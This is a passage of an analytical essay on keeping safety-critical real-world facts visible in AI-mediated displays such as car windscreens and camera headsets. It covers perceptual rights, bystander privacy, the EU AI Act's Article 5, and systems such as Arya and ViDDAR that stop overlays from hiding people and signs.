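A view must show every compulsory item and nothing outside the permitted set, so *K* ⊆ *C*(*v*) ⊆ *A*. Either condition alone can always be met, by showing everything or by showing nothing, but both can be met together only if every compulsory item is also permitted. Two regulators working separately could easily break this condition. A warning that a flood has closed the road ahead fits the windscreen list as traffic information, but a general warning of a missile attack does not clearly belong to any of the list's four kinds. If a phone regulator made such alerts compulsory on every screen, a car maker might have to break one rule to obey the other.

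The forms also need different amounts of information about the world. Software can check permitted content using only its own record of what it draws. Checking compulsory content also requires knowing what is out there. On a ship, software can check that the display shows the rocks because they are in an official database, and the remaining errors come mostly from old or incomplete surveys. No database lists the cyclists on a road, so a car's display can mark only the cyclists its recogniser detects. The display can show whether the recogniser is working without recognising anything on the road, which makes the state of the system a good first entry on a car's compulsory list.

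One-action return is acceptable only when people have time to use it and then act. A ship travelling at 12 knots takes five minutes to cover a nautical mile, so an officer who notices that something is missing can restore the standard display and still change course. A driver close to a cyclist doesn't have that time, so a car can rely on one-action return only for facts that become urgent slowly. The standing notice makes one-action return more useful because it shows people that there is something to restore.

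One-action return is also the only one of the four that inspectors cannot verify by testing a single view. They have to try the action from every state the display can reach, which is feasible for a chart with a fixed menu but not for an AI that composes a new layout each time. The manufacturer can avoid the problem by wiring the control to a separate, simpler program that draws the standard view and takes no instructions from the AI. Inspectors would then need to test only that program and the switch.

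## Who decides which facts are protected

Regulators could write lists for ships and cars because people agree on what those displays are for. The officer has to keep the ship off the rocks, and the driver has to arrive without hitting anyone. Everyday perception has no agreed purpose. Someone walking through a town in a camera headset may be shopping one minute and looking for a friend or avoiding the sight of dogs the next. Someone still has to choose which facts the headset must never hide, and that choice also affects people who aren't wearing one.

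### Criteria for the list

Whether a fact belongs on the list depends on how severe the harm would be if the person missed it, whether anyone could undo that harm, whether the person could learn the fact in some other way, and whether other people rely on their knowing it. A rough estimate of the harm from hiding a fact combines all four:

*L* = *q* × (*H*ₛ + *H*ₒ).

Here *q* is the chance that the fact turns out to matter and the person doesn't learn it in time by other means. *H*ₛ is the resulting harm to that person, and *H*ₒ is the harm to everyone else. Both measure the harm left after any repair, so they are small for a refundable loss but include the full harm of a death.

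Protecting a fact also clutters people's view and limits their freedom to arrange it. A fact belongs on the list if *L* outweighs these drawbacks. Regulators weigh them once, when they write the list. Nobody has reliable numbers for most of these quantities, so the formula is useful mainly for separating harm to the wearer from harm to others.

| What the mediator could hide | Harm, and whether anyone can undo it | Other ways to find out in time | Others who rely on it | Result |
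|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a car's path | Injury or death, often permanent | Almost none | The pedestrian | Protect |
| Price in a shop | Usually a small loss, which a refund repairs | The till | Hardly anyone | Protect against alteration; let the shopper hide it |
| Exit sign | Usually none, but death in a fire | Staff or memory, both unreliable in smoke | People behind them, rescuers | Protect in public buildings |
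| Stranger's face | Usually none | Voice, posture, asking | The stranger, who may prefer a blur | Protect the person's presence, but not their identity |
| Advertisement | Usually none | Many | The advertiser, who has no right to anyone's attention | Don't protect |
| Homeless person | Neglect, and occasionally death | Few | The homeless person | Protect presence and signs of distress |

The exit sign in a cinema shows why a severe harm can justify protecting a fact even when the harm is rare. On nearly every visit, hiding the sign would do no harm and would make the film more enjoyable. A headset could hide the sign until the alarm sounds, but then the wearer's escape would depend on the headset detecting the alarm. The wearer would also have missed the chance to notice the exit on the way in.

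For the stranger's face, the answer depends on which fact the face conveys. A face shows that someone is there, which way they are looking and perhaps that they are frightened, all of which can matter to the wearer's safety or the stranger's. It may also show who they are. A blur that removes identity can leave the person's presence and direction of gaze mostly intact. Fear is harder to preserve, though the mediator could keep the expression and change the features.

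The criteria don't consider who hid the information, which matters for prices and advertisements. O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting People, Places & Media*, imagine Pepsi using people's headsets to cover Coca-Cola's advertisements, and a shopping display that misleads people about the discount available online. A shopper who chooses to hide every advertisement loses about as much information as one whose headset hides only Coca-Cola's on Pepsi's behalf. But only the second shopper has grounds for complaint, because someone else chose what they would see to influence what they buy.

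### Perceptual rights

O'Hagan and colleagues argue that everyday augmented reality may require new human rights. They propose two rights concerning perception:

- *Perceptual agency* concerns which elements of reality someone may alter, add to or remove. People already have wide freedom over their own appearance, for example, but it is less clear what right they have to alter the appearance of a passer-by.
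- *Perceptual autonomy* is a person's right to control what they perceive, and so who may mediate it.

They also describe two areas of conflict that any set of rights would have to settle:

- *Cognitive autonomy* sets people's freedom to think and act for themselves against manipulation through what they perceive, including manipulation they have agreed to.
- *Perceptual integrity* sets freedom of expression, and the trust people place in what they perceive, against the spread of false or misleading information.

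Perceptual autonomy explains what is wrong in the Pepsi example. Cognitive autonomy explains why a shopper's consent may not excuse the misleading discount, since the shopper agreed to recommendations without knowing whose interests they served.

The proposed rights can also conflict. In another of their examples, someone adds a virtual rainbow to their appearance to show solidarity with LGBTQ+ people, and a passer-by's headset removes or replaces it. The first person can appeal to perceptual agency over their own appearance, and the passer-by to perceptual autonomy. O'Hagan and colleagues do not settle this conflict, and they present the essay as meant to provoke further work.

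An opposing view is that existing rights may be enough if courts interpret them properly for the new technology. The European Convention on Human Rights already protects freedom of thought and the freedom to receive information without interference by public authority. A court could plausibly apply the freedom to receive information to a government that ordered headset makers to erase a protest from view. It would be harder to apply to a company that did the same on its own initiative, although consumer or competition law might help.

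O'Hagan and colleagues reply that legal protection tends to arrive late and to punish harm after it has happened. They point out that it is still hard to stop people from taking phone pictures up others' clothing. This is a good argument against relying on the courts alone, but it applies to new rights as well as old ones. A person whose headset hid a cyclist would invoke either kind of right only after the collision.

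Technical restrictions can act earlier. O'Hagan and colleagues object that these often block a device's whole capability, including its harmless uses, and that nobody has yet settled what mediators should be allowed to do. An invariant can be narrower. For example, it can forbid a headset from erasing people but still let it erase advertisements. But someone has to list what is protected before software can enforce it. Existing or new rights can help decide who has a claim to be on that list.

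### What users should be able to waive

A simple answer is that users should be able to waive every protection. Adults are free to close their eyes, wear earplugs or stare at a phone. The people who write the list don't know what a given wearer fears or is busy with, and showing wearers things they have asked not to see is treating them like children.

This is a good reason to let people remove advertisements. It also supports removing a phobia trigger, within limits. Someone with a severe fear of dogs might be able to visit a park if the headset hid every dog, but they could trip over one or fail to notice that it was about to bite. The headset could instead draw a plain grey shape with the dog's size, position and movement, so the wearer would know where the animal was without having to see its teeth. The protected fact is then that an animal is there, and the wearer can choose how it looks.

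Users should not be able to waive every protection, because other people sometimes bear the harm. A driver who finds cyclists distracting and asks the windscreen to hide them can accept the risk to themselves but not the risk to the cyclists. For the same reason, people may wear a blindfold at home but not while driving. In the formula, a waiver removes the harm to the user, *H*ₛ, but leaves the harm to others, *H*ₒ. If *H*ₒ alone is enough to justify a protection, the user should not be able to waive it.

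Hiding homeless people is a harder case, because one person's choice makes almost no difference. O'Hagan and colleagues cite earlier work warning that well-meant software for beautifying a street could lead to the "removal of poverty from sight". Suppose a homeless man collapses on a cold night, 300 people walk past, and each has an independent 1% chance of stopping to help. The chance that nobody stops is

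0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If one of the 300 has hidden homeless people from view, the chance that nobody stops rises by about 0.05 percentage points. If 270 of them have, only 30 can see him, and the chance is 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%. The numbers are invented, but they show how waivers that are harmless individually can be deadly when many people make them. A regulator therefore has to consider what happens if many people use a setting, especially if it is on by default.

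Deleting homeless people from the wearer's view is different from looking away from them, which a defender of the setting could point out many people already do and no law forbids. A person who looks away has usually seen that someone is there, and may turn back if something looks wrong. A reasonable compromise would let the wearer soften or simplify how people look, but forbid deleting them or hiding that one of them is lying on the ground.

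Discounts also complicate waivers. O'Hagan and colleagues note that Amazon uses advertising to reduce the price of devices, and they expect the same for headsets. If users can waive a protection, a manufacturer can offer a discount for waiving it, and people with little money will be the most likely to accept. One remedy is to let users waive protections for their own purposes but not for the benefit of someone selling to them. For instance, a shopper could hide all the prices in a shop but could not authorise the shop to display false ones, because shoppers know when they can't see a price but have no reason to check a false one.

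Waivers should also expire, since people forget what they have hidden. A standing notice like the one on a ship's chart would help, as would a setting that lasts for one journey unless the wearer renews it.

### Bystanders and Google's glasses

Protecting a fact keeps it visible, but a bystander may want to be harder to see. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google designed its new glasses to redact bystanders' faces before its Gemini assistant processes an image. A light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video, and sensors should block the camera if someone covers the light. Pogorelec notes that these are design intentions, and advises testing the redaction before allowing the glasses into a room with sensitive material on display.

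A face could be blurred in the image sent to the assistant, in the recording the wearer keeps, or in the wearer's own view. Google's redaction covers only the first. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN story, states that the redaction does not apply to photos and videos the wearer saves. It can't apply to the wearer's view either, because the glasses have no display, as Brown (2026) notes in *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*. A bystander who reads that the glasses "block faces" could easily expect broader protection.

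This arrangement largely avoids a conflict with protected facts for sighted wearers, who still see the stranger directly. The glasses remove the face only from what Gemini receives. But the glasses also support spoken descriptions for people with impaired vision, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered Smartglasses Debut* (2026). If the redaction applies to those descriptions, a blind wearer may never hear that the person opposite looks frightened or is staring at them. Google could reduce this problem by having the glasses extract the expression and gaze direction before removing the face.

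Meta makes a similar distinction between saving a picture and using the camera to answer a question. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) says that the recording light signals photos, videos and streaming, and that for AI features Meta will take steps such as removing key identifying information. Meta leaves the light off during AI use on the grounds that people stop noticing a light that blinks constantly. That is a fair point, but without the light bystanders can't tell whether the camera is on, so they have to trust Meta to remove identifying information.

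An alert that someone nearby is wearing smart glasses is of limited use to people who can't act on it. Juston Payne, a senior director of product management at Google, told CNN that such alerts can be "weirdly disempowering" because people don't know what to do next. A worker may not want to confront a boss who is wearing the glasses, and asking a stranger to stop recording may not feel safe.

The companies currently set most of these rules themselves. Wearers of Google's glasses must agree not to record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who does. Its app store also bans apps that use the camera to identify faces in real time. Meta may set different rules. Biometric Update reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and 75 other organisations have called on Meta to abandon a proposed feature, known internally as "NameTag", that could let wearers identify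 people. A rule against hiding facts would not prevent this, because displaying a stranger's name hides nothing, so bystanders need a separate rule about what a mediator may add.

Bystanders should not always be able to demand that a camera headset blur them. If the wearer is about to be attacked, the attacker's wish for privacy should not make the attacker harder to see. A workable rule would give bystanders a strong claim over what the device stores, sends or identifies, and a much weaker one over what the wearer sees at that moment.

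European law recently gave bystanders one protection that a wearer cannot waive for them. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes a prohibition in force since 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers images, videos, audio and "similar material", so it would probably apply to a headset that made passers-by appear naked, even if the wearer knew the picture was false. It also suggests a middle way in the argument over perceptual rights, since lawmakers banned one specific use of AI rather than creating a general right or waiting for courts to reinterpret an old one.

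### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers

The new ban adds to Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The part most relevant to mediators, Article 5(1)(a), bans certain manipulative techniques and has applied since 2 February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains its conditions, drawing on European Commission guidelines. This provision applies only if a company puts the system on the market or into service, or someone uses it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm.

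Suppose a food company pays to have a headset hide the allergy warnings on its products. This deceives shoppers, leads them to buy food they would have avoided, and could kill them, so it should meet every condition of the ban. A mediator that hides changes by making them during blinks might also count as using a subliminal technique if the change led to a harmful decision. The ban also covers harm to people other than the person deceived, and it can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

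Many of the failures in earlier sections would still fall outside it:

| Case | Why the ban probably doesn't apply |
|---|---|
| Labels make a driver miss a cyclist | Clutter is dangerous but is not obviously a deceptive technique |
| A display overstates a discount by a few euros | The harm to each shopper is small, although regulators also consider scale |
| A wearer asks to have homeless people removed | The wearer is not deceived, and the harm is hard to trace to one decision |
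| An assistant mistranslates a warning sign | The guidelines exempt misleading output from AI errors if the provider has warned that they can happen |

The exemption for AI errors matters most for systems that mediate perception. A warning in the settings menu that translations may be wrong is little help to someone reading a mistranslated sign. The guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory points out, so a court could take a stricter view.

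O'Hagan and colleagues criticised a draft of the Act for overlooking manipulation that is open or even consensual. The final text partly addresses this criticism. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the text can cover people who are aware of a technique but can't resist its effect. Open persuasion that uses accurate information remains lawful, as does manipulation that causes no significant harm.

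Even where Article 5 applies, it works differently from an invariant, because deciding whether harm is significant takes a case-by-case judgement of its severity, duration, reversibility and scale, and of how vulnerable the affected people are. These factors resemble the criteria for choosing protected facts, but a headset cannot evaluate them thirty times a second. The article can deter companies from building deceptive products, but it doesn't specify which objects their software must leave alone.

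### Compulsory content and propaganda

Any authority that can make content compulsory can also use that power for propaganda. If software keeps listed items in view against the user's wishes, a government could add a portrait of the president alongside "people in the road" just by editing the list. Better enforcement would make the portrait harder to avoid. The headset would redraw it wherever the user turned, so they could not look away as they could from a poster.

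Well-intentioned rules can create the same power. O'Hagan and colleagues suggest that their rainbow example may point to some virtual content that others should have to see, as if it were real and unalterable. The wish to protect a minority's self-expression from erasure is easy to sympathise with, but freedom to express a view does not normally include a power to make others look at it. O'Hagan and colleagues also discuss Northern Ireland and parts of Scotland, where displaying flags causes continuing friction. If a community's virtual symbols could not be removed, a local majority could keep its flags permanently in its neighbours' view.

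Emergency alerts are a partial counterexample, since governments have long had compulsory access to many phones and have not filled them with slogans. But alerts are rare and brief, and people notice when a government misuses one. An item on a headset's list could stay in view all day and soon seem normal. Article 5 would not be a dependable safeguard either, because the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, also apply to the prohibited practices (DLA Piper, 2025).

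The safest limit is for the list to mostly forbid hiding things that are physically present and to require displaying as few messages as possible. A rule against erasing pedestrians gives the government no new way to send people messages, and a wearer can check compliance by taking the headset off. A duty to display messages does give the government that power, so it should cover only urgent warnings that name their sender and disappear after a set time.

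This limit has a loophole, because a government could put up real posters and then forbid headsets to hide them. The list should therefore protect objects for the danger they pose or the help they offer, never for the opinions they express. By the criteria above, a political poster deserves no more protection than an advertisement. A ruling party could still claim that ignoring its posters endangers the nation, so the body that writes the list should be independent of those who issue the messages. It should also publish every entry with reasons and an expiry date, and anyone should be able to challenge an entry in court.

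## Enforcing rules against covering real objects

A rule that pedestrians must stay visible has to apply to every program that draws on the display. A windscreen might show a turn arrow from one company and a parking offer from another, and neither company can foresee where someone will step into the road. In 2017, Microsoft's guidelines for its HoloLens headset asked developers not to cover too much of the wearer's view, but the headset did not enforce them. In *Securing Augmented Reality Output*, Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues (2017) had the operating system enforce such rules. Their prototype, Arya, checks what each app draws and modifies anything that breaks a rule.

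### From an app's request to the display

Arya treats all apps as untrusted, because an app may be malicious, contain a bug or have fallen under someone else's control. It assumes that the operating system and the hardware work properly. Content passes through these stages:

1. Cameras and other sensors record the scene.
2. Recognisers detect objects in the recordings, such as people, cars and signs.
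3. An input module gives each app only the detected objects it needs, so a game can find the table without receiving video of the room.
4. Apps ask to create, move or change virtual objects.
5. The output policy module compares the virtual objects with the detected real ones and modifies those that break a rule.
6. The display draws the result.

Arya controls each virtual object separately, so it can make a label that covers a cyclist transparent and leave the rest of the navigation app alone. *How to Safely Augment Reality* (Lebeck, Kohno and Roesner, 2016) had considered two alternatives. If apps draw in windows, as on a desktop computer, the system decides where each window goes but not what appears inside it. The other option is to let apps draw anywhere, which leaves the system with no control.

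Each rule, or output policy, pairs a condition with a mechanism. The rule for drivers is:

- *Condition:* a virtual object is in front of a pedestrian or a road sign.
- *Mechanism:* set the object's opacity to zero.

Lebeck and colleagues adapted their rule against covering real objects from the city of Portland's guidance on trees that hide road signs. Such guidelines only describe what people should avoid, so policy writers must separately specify how the computer responds to a violation. They choose both the condition that triggers the rule and the response from a fixed set of options, because a badly written rule could freeze the display if it could contain arbitrary code.

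The system has to keep checking the rule after an app makes a request. If an app pins a label to an empty stretch of road and a pedestrian then walks behind it, the label hides the pedestrian even though the app has made no new request. The same can happen when the viewer turns their head. Arya therefore checks rules about real objects on every frame, though Lebeck and colleagues note that every 100 milliseconds might be enough.

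On each frame, Arya updates its model of the scene, sets a maximum opacity for each virtual object, and only then handles new requests. If an app asks to make a label fully opaque while its maximum is zero, the label stays invisible. Without a stored maximum, an app could keep making the label opaque for one frame at a time. Arya notifies the app that the maximum has changed but does not give the reason, because the reason would reveal that a person is there. An app could still learn something by moving a label around and recording where its maximum drops.

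### Why rules may only make content less intrusive

Arya's mechanisms can make a virtual object smaller, slower or more transparent, or remove it, but they can't do the reverse. This restriction lets rules from different authors work together.

Suppose one rule caps a label's opacity at 50% and another caps it at 30%. An opacity of 30% satisfies both. If the app requests opacity *a* and the active rules set caps *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, Arya displays the label at

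min(*a*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ).

The rules give the same result in any order, and a third rule with a cap of 60% changes nothing while the 30% cap is active. Caps can't conflict, because an opacity of zero satisfies all of them. They can't produce a cycle either, because no rule can raise the opacity again.

Rules that move objects lack this property. One rule could move a label off a pedestrian and onto a road sign, and another could move it back. Lebeck and colleagues left such rules out, which means losing labels that would have been harmless if moved a few centimetres.

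The argument against cycles applies only to a single frame. Over several frames, a rule can still cycle, depending on what its condition measures. If a rule tested whether the pedestrian was hidden, making the label transparent would end the violation and lift the cap on its opacity. The label would then hide the pedestrian again, and the display would flicker. Testing whether the label is in front of the pedestrian, regardless of the label's opacity, avoids the flicker.

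### A speed test with perfect recognition

Lebeck and colleagues tested Arya in virtual scenes of a home, an office and a drive, which stood in for the real world. The recognisers read tags that the experimenters had attached to people and signs, so they never missed one. In the driving scene, the rules stopped advertisements from hiding pedestrians and blocked text messages while the car was moving.

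To measure how much computation enforcing a rule required, the experimenters put 500 overlapping virtual objects in front of the viewer, moved all of them on every frame, and made every object break the rule under test.

| Rule in force | Frames per second | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 19.5 ms |
| Limit objects' speed | 51.3 | 19.5 ms |
| Don't cover pedestrians or road signs | 49.0 | 20.4 ms |
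| Don't cover exit signs | 43.7 | 22.9 ms |
| Don't fill too much of the display | 39.2 | 25.5 ms |
| Don't cover another app's objects | 32.3 | 31.0 ms |

The last rule requires the most computation because the software has to compare virtual objects with one another. An early version ran at under two frames per second until Lebeck and colleagues removed repeated calculations. In a more realistic test with 48 objects and seven active rules, the slowdown was negligible.

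The pedestrian rule therefore adds only about a millisecond per frame, even under a heavy load, once the software has the pedestrians' positions. The test leaves out the time and errors involved in finding them, which are the harder problem on a real road.

### Overlays that should stay

Arya's rules can hide safety warnings. Arya is designed on the assumption that a view is safer when it is closer to the unmediated one, which is true when the added objects are advertisements but can be false when they are warnings. Suppose a car detects a cyclist in the dark and draws a bright warning symbol on top of them. Because the symbol covers a protected person, the rule makes it transparent, and the driver sees only a dark road. The rule about covering other apps' objects has a similar flaw. If a collision warning appears in front of an advertisement, the rule removes the warning and leaves the advertisement.

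Lebeck and colleagues suggest giving safety-critical apps priority, and they mention moving a safety message to a place where it hides nobody. Both ideas are sensible but weaken the guarantee. Someone has to vet an exempt app, because a bug in it could hide a cyclist, and moving messages brings back the risk of cycles. A rule that warnings must have an opacity of at least 80% would also conflict with any cap below 80%. Designers can avoid much of this trouble by using a thin outline around the cyclist, which can be fully opaque while covering almost none of the rider, or a warning sound, which covers nothing.

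Arya also controls only when and where content appears, so a label that reads "Road clear" next to a cyclist breaks no rule. In a 2016 paper, Lebeck and colleagues suggested that the system could sometimes control what apps draw, for example by letting apps cover road signs only with objects that follow a set template. A template could limit an app to translating the sign, but the translation could still be wrong.

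Arya's approach would stop a headset from erasing a cyclist only if the erasure used a virtual object. If an app paints a patch of false tarmac over the cyclist, a rule covering cyclists would make the patch transparent, because it is a virtual object in front of a protected person. But if other software removes the cyclist from the camera image before any app draws on it, the output module has no virtual object to test. This kind of removal is already fast enough for a headset. The system in *A Real-Time Diminished Reality Approach to Privacy in MR Collaboration* removes chosen objects at 20 or more frames per second with a single mobile depth camera. To detect such removal on a camera headset, the check has to compare the final image with the raw video.

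### Learning where to put overlays

Making a label transparent keeps it from hiding people, but also makes it useless to the driver. In *Adaptive Fog-Based Output Security for Augmented Reality*, Ahn, Gorlatova and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to move virtual objects out of the way, because they argued that nobody can write rules for every combination of content and surroundings. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In a simulated space containing one large sign, virtual objects flew along random paths, and the network learned to reposition them. The reward rose when an object moved sideways away from the sign, and fell when the object came between the viewer and the sign or strayed from the place the app had requested.

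Over a minute, virtual objects covered an average of 34% of the display with no rule, 21% with a transparency rule like Arya's, and 7% when the network moved objects as well. All nine people who compared pairs of still images preferred the network's layouts to Arya's. But the percentages refer to the whole display, so a layout that covers only 7% of it could still hide the entire sign. Ahn and colleagues point out that a system could score 0% by deleting every virtual object.

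The reward for moving away from the sign can't serve as an invariant, because other goals can outweigh it. A label gains 2 points for each metre it moves directly sideways from the sign and loses 1.5 for leaving its requested place, so moving raises its score. Suppose an app maker complains that labels drift too far, and a designer raises the penalty to 4 points per metre. No move in any direction then raises the score, so a label that starts in front of the sign stays there.

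Ahn and colleagues kept a fixed transparency rule alongside the network. This is a good arrangement for a car too. The network can propose any position, as long as a rule that it can't override checks the result.

### Judging what an overlay means

A fixed list of protected objects will have gaps, and it ignores context. A stop sign matters at a junction but not on a shop shelf. ViDDAR instead uses a vision-language model to list the important objects, then measures how much of each is covered. It raises an alarm when virtual content covers at least 25% of an object. In *ViDDAR*, Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova (2025) chose that threshold after examining the test images, so the system's 92% accuracy may be slightly overstated.

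A driver in a new scene would also face a delay longer than 533 milliseconds, because that figure excludes the time the vision-language model takes to name the object. A query to that model typically takes more than six seconds, and in the prototype the user has to start it by hand. A car maker could put cyclists and pedestrians on the list permanently, as Arya does, and use the model only to add unusual items.

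The prompt asks for a single object, which suits test images that each contain one. When Xiu and colleagues asked for every important object instead, the model included the right one in 93.1% of scenes, up from 91.8%. Overall accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.9% because the system raised more false alarms about unimportant objects. Accuracy is the wrong score for choosing between the two versions because it counts both kinds of error equally, even though a miss can hide a person from a driver and a false alarm only dims a label.

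ViDDAR has a separate detector for content that misleads without hiding anything. In one example, a virtual plant on top of a smart speaker makes the speaker look like a flowerpot, so someone might water it. The detector raises an alarm only if the virtual object is well aligned with the real one, matches its visual style and misrepresents what it is. About a quarter of its alarms were false, and it missed about 16% of the misleading images.

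VIM-Sense looks for altered signs and misleading additions, and its results depend heavily on how its prompt describes the user. In *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) told the model that the user is "not so easy to be fooled". With this prompt, the system missed 26 of 241 manipulated clips and raised false alarms on 24 of 211 harmless ones. When they described the user as easily fooled, it missed 13 but raised 125 false alarms. The original prompt is more accurate, but its description of users doesn't fit the evidence on change blindness.

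False alarms are a bigger problem when manipulation is rare. If one view in 1,000 contained a manipulation, then out of 100,000 views the original prompt would catch about 89 of the 100 manipulated ones and wrongly flag about 11,400 others, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. That proportion might be higher in ordinary use, because Xiu and Gorlatova deliberately made many of the harmless clips resemble manipulated ones. Even so, people would probably switch off a detector that interrupted them this often.

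Two later papers followed up on this work. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on headset videos in which virtual items sometimes contradicted each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside text directing people right. In *Real-Time Visual Obstruction Detection in Surgical Augmented Reality*, Yang, Xiu and colleagues (2026) adapted the check for covered objects to surgical instruments and ran it on a nearby computer instead of over the internet.

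| Detector | What it looks for | Test material | Correct | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViDDAR | Covered objects | 306 pairs of images | 92.15% | 0.53 s, after naming the object |
| ViDDAR | Misleading combinations | 114 pairs of images | 82.46% | 9.62 s |
| VIM-Sense | Altered or added information | 452 pairs of videos | 88.94% | 7.17 s |
| GPT-5, the most accurate of the 11 models | Contradictory virtual items | 312 videos | 88.14% | 19.29 s |
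| Yang and colleagues | Covered surgical instruments | 350 images | 87.43% | 0.48 s |

The fastest of the 11 models took 4.14 seconds, far too slow for driving, and was right 58% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. All 11 date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones are probably more accurate. Checks for contradictions also miss cases where two virtual signs agree but are both wrong.

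For now, slow checks of meaning are best suited to content that stays in one place, such as a label on a building. A system could run the check before it first displays the label, when a ten-second delay does no harm.

Other tools that a platform offers to every app may help dishonest apps make misleading content more convincing. *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Perceptual Quality Assessment and Autonomous Content Adjustment* (2026) presents a system that automatically adjusts the position and size of virtual objects, and 90% of participants agreed that it made the objects fit into the scene better. Good alignment is also one of ViDDAR's three conditions for virtual content to mislead people.

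### How recogniser misses weaken the guarantee

In practice, a rule against covering cyclists protects only the cyclists whom the recogniser detects. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that drivers meet 10,000 cyclists, that labels would cover 5% of them if there were no rule, and that the recogniser misses 2%. If the misses have nothing to do with where the labels are, the number who stay covered is

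10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10.

Without the rule it would be 500, so the rule prevents 98% of the cases.

Darkness and rain make cyclists harder to detect. Suppose one encounter in ten happens in these conditions, and the recogniser then misses 15.5% of cyclists, compared with 0.5% at other times. The average miss rate is still 2%. If labels cover 5% of cyclists in all conditions, they still cover 10 missed cyclists in every 10,000 encounters, but about eight of those are now in the dark or the rain.

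A display may also draw more graphics, such as lane markings and road edges, when visibility is poor. Suppose labels cover 23% of cyclists in those conditions and 3% at other times, with the average still at 5%.

| Conditions | Cyclists | Covered without the rule | Missed by the recogniser | Still covered with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 3%, or 270 | 0.5% | 1.4 |
| Dark or raining | 1,000 | 23%, or 230 | 15.5% | 35.7 |
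| All | 10,000 | 5%, or 500 | 2% | 37 |

The number of cyclists who stay covered has risen from 10 to 37, although neither average has changed. If *c* is the chance that a label covers a cyclist in given conditions and *q* is the chance that the recogniser misses them, the average of the product is

E[*cq*] = E[*c*] E[*q*] + Cov(*c*, *q*).

The covariance is positive when labels and misses increase together, and two separate averages don't show it. A manufacturer should therefore report the miss rate among cyclists whom a label would otherwise cover. Here that rate is 37 out of 500, or 7.4%, nearly four times the headline figure.

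Checking thirty frames a second helps less than it seems to, because the same darkness affects every frame. If misses on successive frames were independent, a recogniser with a 2% miss rate would almost never miss the same cyclist ten times in a row. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (2025) combines a model's outputs over time with a particle filter, which maintains many weighted guesses about the scene and updates them as new frames arrive. This should bridge brief dropouts, but it can't recover a cyclist who wasn't detected in any frame.

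The rule also needs a margin for detection delay. A cyclist crossing the road at 5 metres a second moves half a metre if recognition takes 100 milliseconds, and 2.7 metres if it takes 533 milliseconds, as it does in ViDDAR. Labels should stay clear of everywhere the cyclist could have reached in that time.

### What to do when the recogniser is unsure

Lebeck and colleagues suggest that recognisers could report how confident they are, and that the output module could combine these values over several frames. A designer still has to decide what happens to a label in front of a shape that might be a cyclist. Let *p* be the probability that it is one, *H* the harm of covering a real cyclist, and *B* the benefit lost by hiding the label for a moment. Hiding the label is the better choice when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which means when

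*p* > *B* / (*H* + *B*).

If covering a cyclist is 1,000 times worse than losing a street name, the street name should disappear whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. The threshold is higher for a warning about ice, because the driver loses more without it.

A recogniser's confidence values are unlikely to be accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, and a recogniser that misses a cyclist completely may report no confidence value for the cyclist at all. Other fallbacks depend less on these values.

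| Fallback | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the label | The driver loses no information | It may cover a cyclist |
| Hide labels near any doubtful shape | Only a few labels disappear | It doesn't help with complete misses, and labels may flicker |
| Send the image to a larger model | It keeps labels that turn out to be harmless | The driver may have to act before the answer arrives |
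| Clear optional labels from the road area in poor conditions | It works even for complete misses | The driver loses directions when the road is hard to see |
| Announce that detection is unreliable | The driver can watch more carefully | Drivers may learn to ignore the message |

In the surgical system, a small model names the instruments in view, and a segmentation model outlines the instruments named. If the number of names matches the number of outlines, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, it sends the image to a model four times the size of the small one. But because the segmentation model searches only for the named instruments, if the small model overlooks one of two instruments, both counts are one and the system accepts the incomplete answer. The test images contained only one instrument each, so they couldn't reveal this problem.

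For a car, clearing the road area of labels in poor conditions is probably the best default. Light and rain sensors can trigger it, and like speed and brake pressure, they don't depend on recognition. In the example above, it would cut the number of cyclists who stay covered from 37 to between one and two, without a better recogniser. Directions could move to the bottom of the windscreen or to speech. UN Regulation No. 176 also restricts windscreen content without relying on recognition. If a camera headset's picture is itself too dark, clearing labels won't help, and the wearer may have to stop and take the headset off.

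### From the laboratory to commercial devices

In *ARTOO-DARTU*, Fronk, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a rule against covering real objects on a HoloLens 2 headset, with a nearby computer doing the recognition. The headset displayed a mobile robot's position and status in a floating sphere and a thought bubble, which became fully transparent whenever they overlapped real objects or text. Thirty-four people played a game based on fetching stock in a warehouse. With the rule active, they were 39% faster overall and 61% faster on the parts that required seeing the real boxes and labels.

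The robot's status displays made people faster only when the rule was active, so app makers may have a commercial reason to accept such rules. The benefit could be smaller in a real warehouse, because Fronk and colleagues designed the game to study obstruction. In their simulation of a warehouse with ten robots, the displays hid the worker's target label in only 0.4% of the frames where that label was in view.

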